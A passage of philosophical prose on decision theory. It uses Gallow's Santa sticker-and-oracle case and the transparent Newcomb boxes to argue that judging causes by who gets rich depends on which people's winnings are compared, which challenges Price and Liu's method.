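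Using riches to find causes has a further problem. In another of Gallow's examples, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. You can put a sticker on either gift, and this doesn't affect who opens which. An oracle with reliable news from the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on will contain the toy. Some people think you should put it on your own gift, and one philosopher has concluded that doing so would cause Santa to have given you the toy. Gallow assumes that it would not.

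Suppose Santa gives you the toy half the time, and the oracle always reports truthfully whether the gift with the sticker contains it. The chance of getting the toy depends on which people we count:

| | Everyone | Only those told "toy" |
|---|---|---|
| Always put the sticker on their own gift | 50% | 100% |
| Always put the sticker on their sister's gift | 50% | 0% |

The sticker is useless if we count everyone, but it seems to work perfectly if we count only people who heard the same news as you. The transparent boxes raise the same question of whom to count. People who would leave the thousand do far better on average among everyone who enters the room, yet among those who see the million, people who take both always have $1,000 more.

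Comparing everyone's winnings gives Gallow's answer about the sticker and Drescher's answer about the transparent boxes. Comparing only the winnings of people with the same evidence reverses both answers. Price and Liu say that a case is no counterexample to their method if it is unclear who gets rich. But in these two cases the winnings are clear, and a subjectivist still has to decide whose winnings to compare before she can draw an arrow. She can't appeal to causes to decide this, because she is using the comparison to find out what the causes are.
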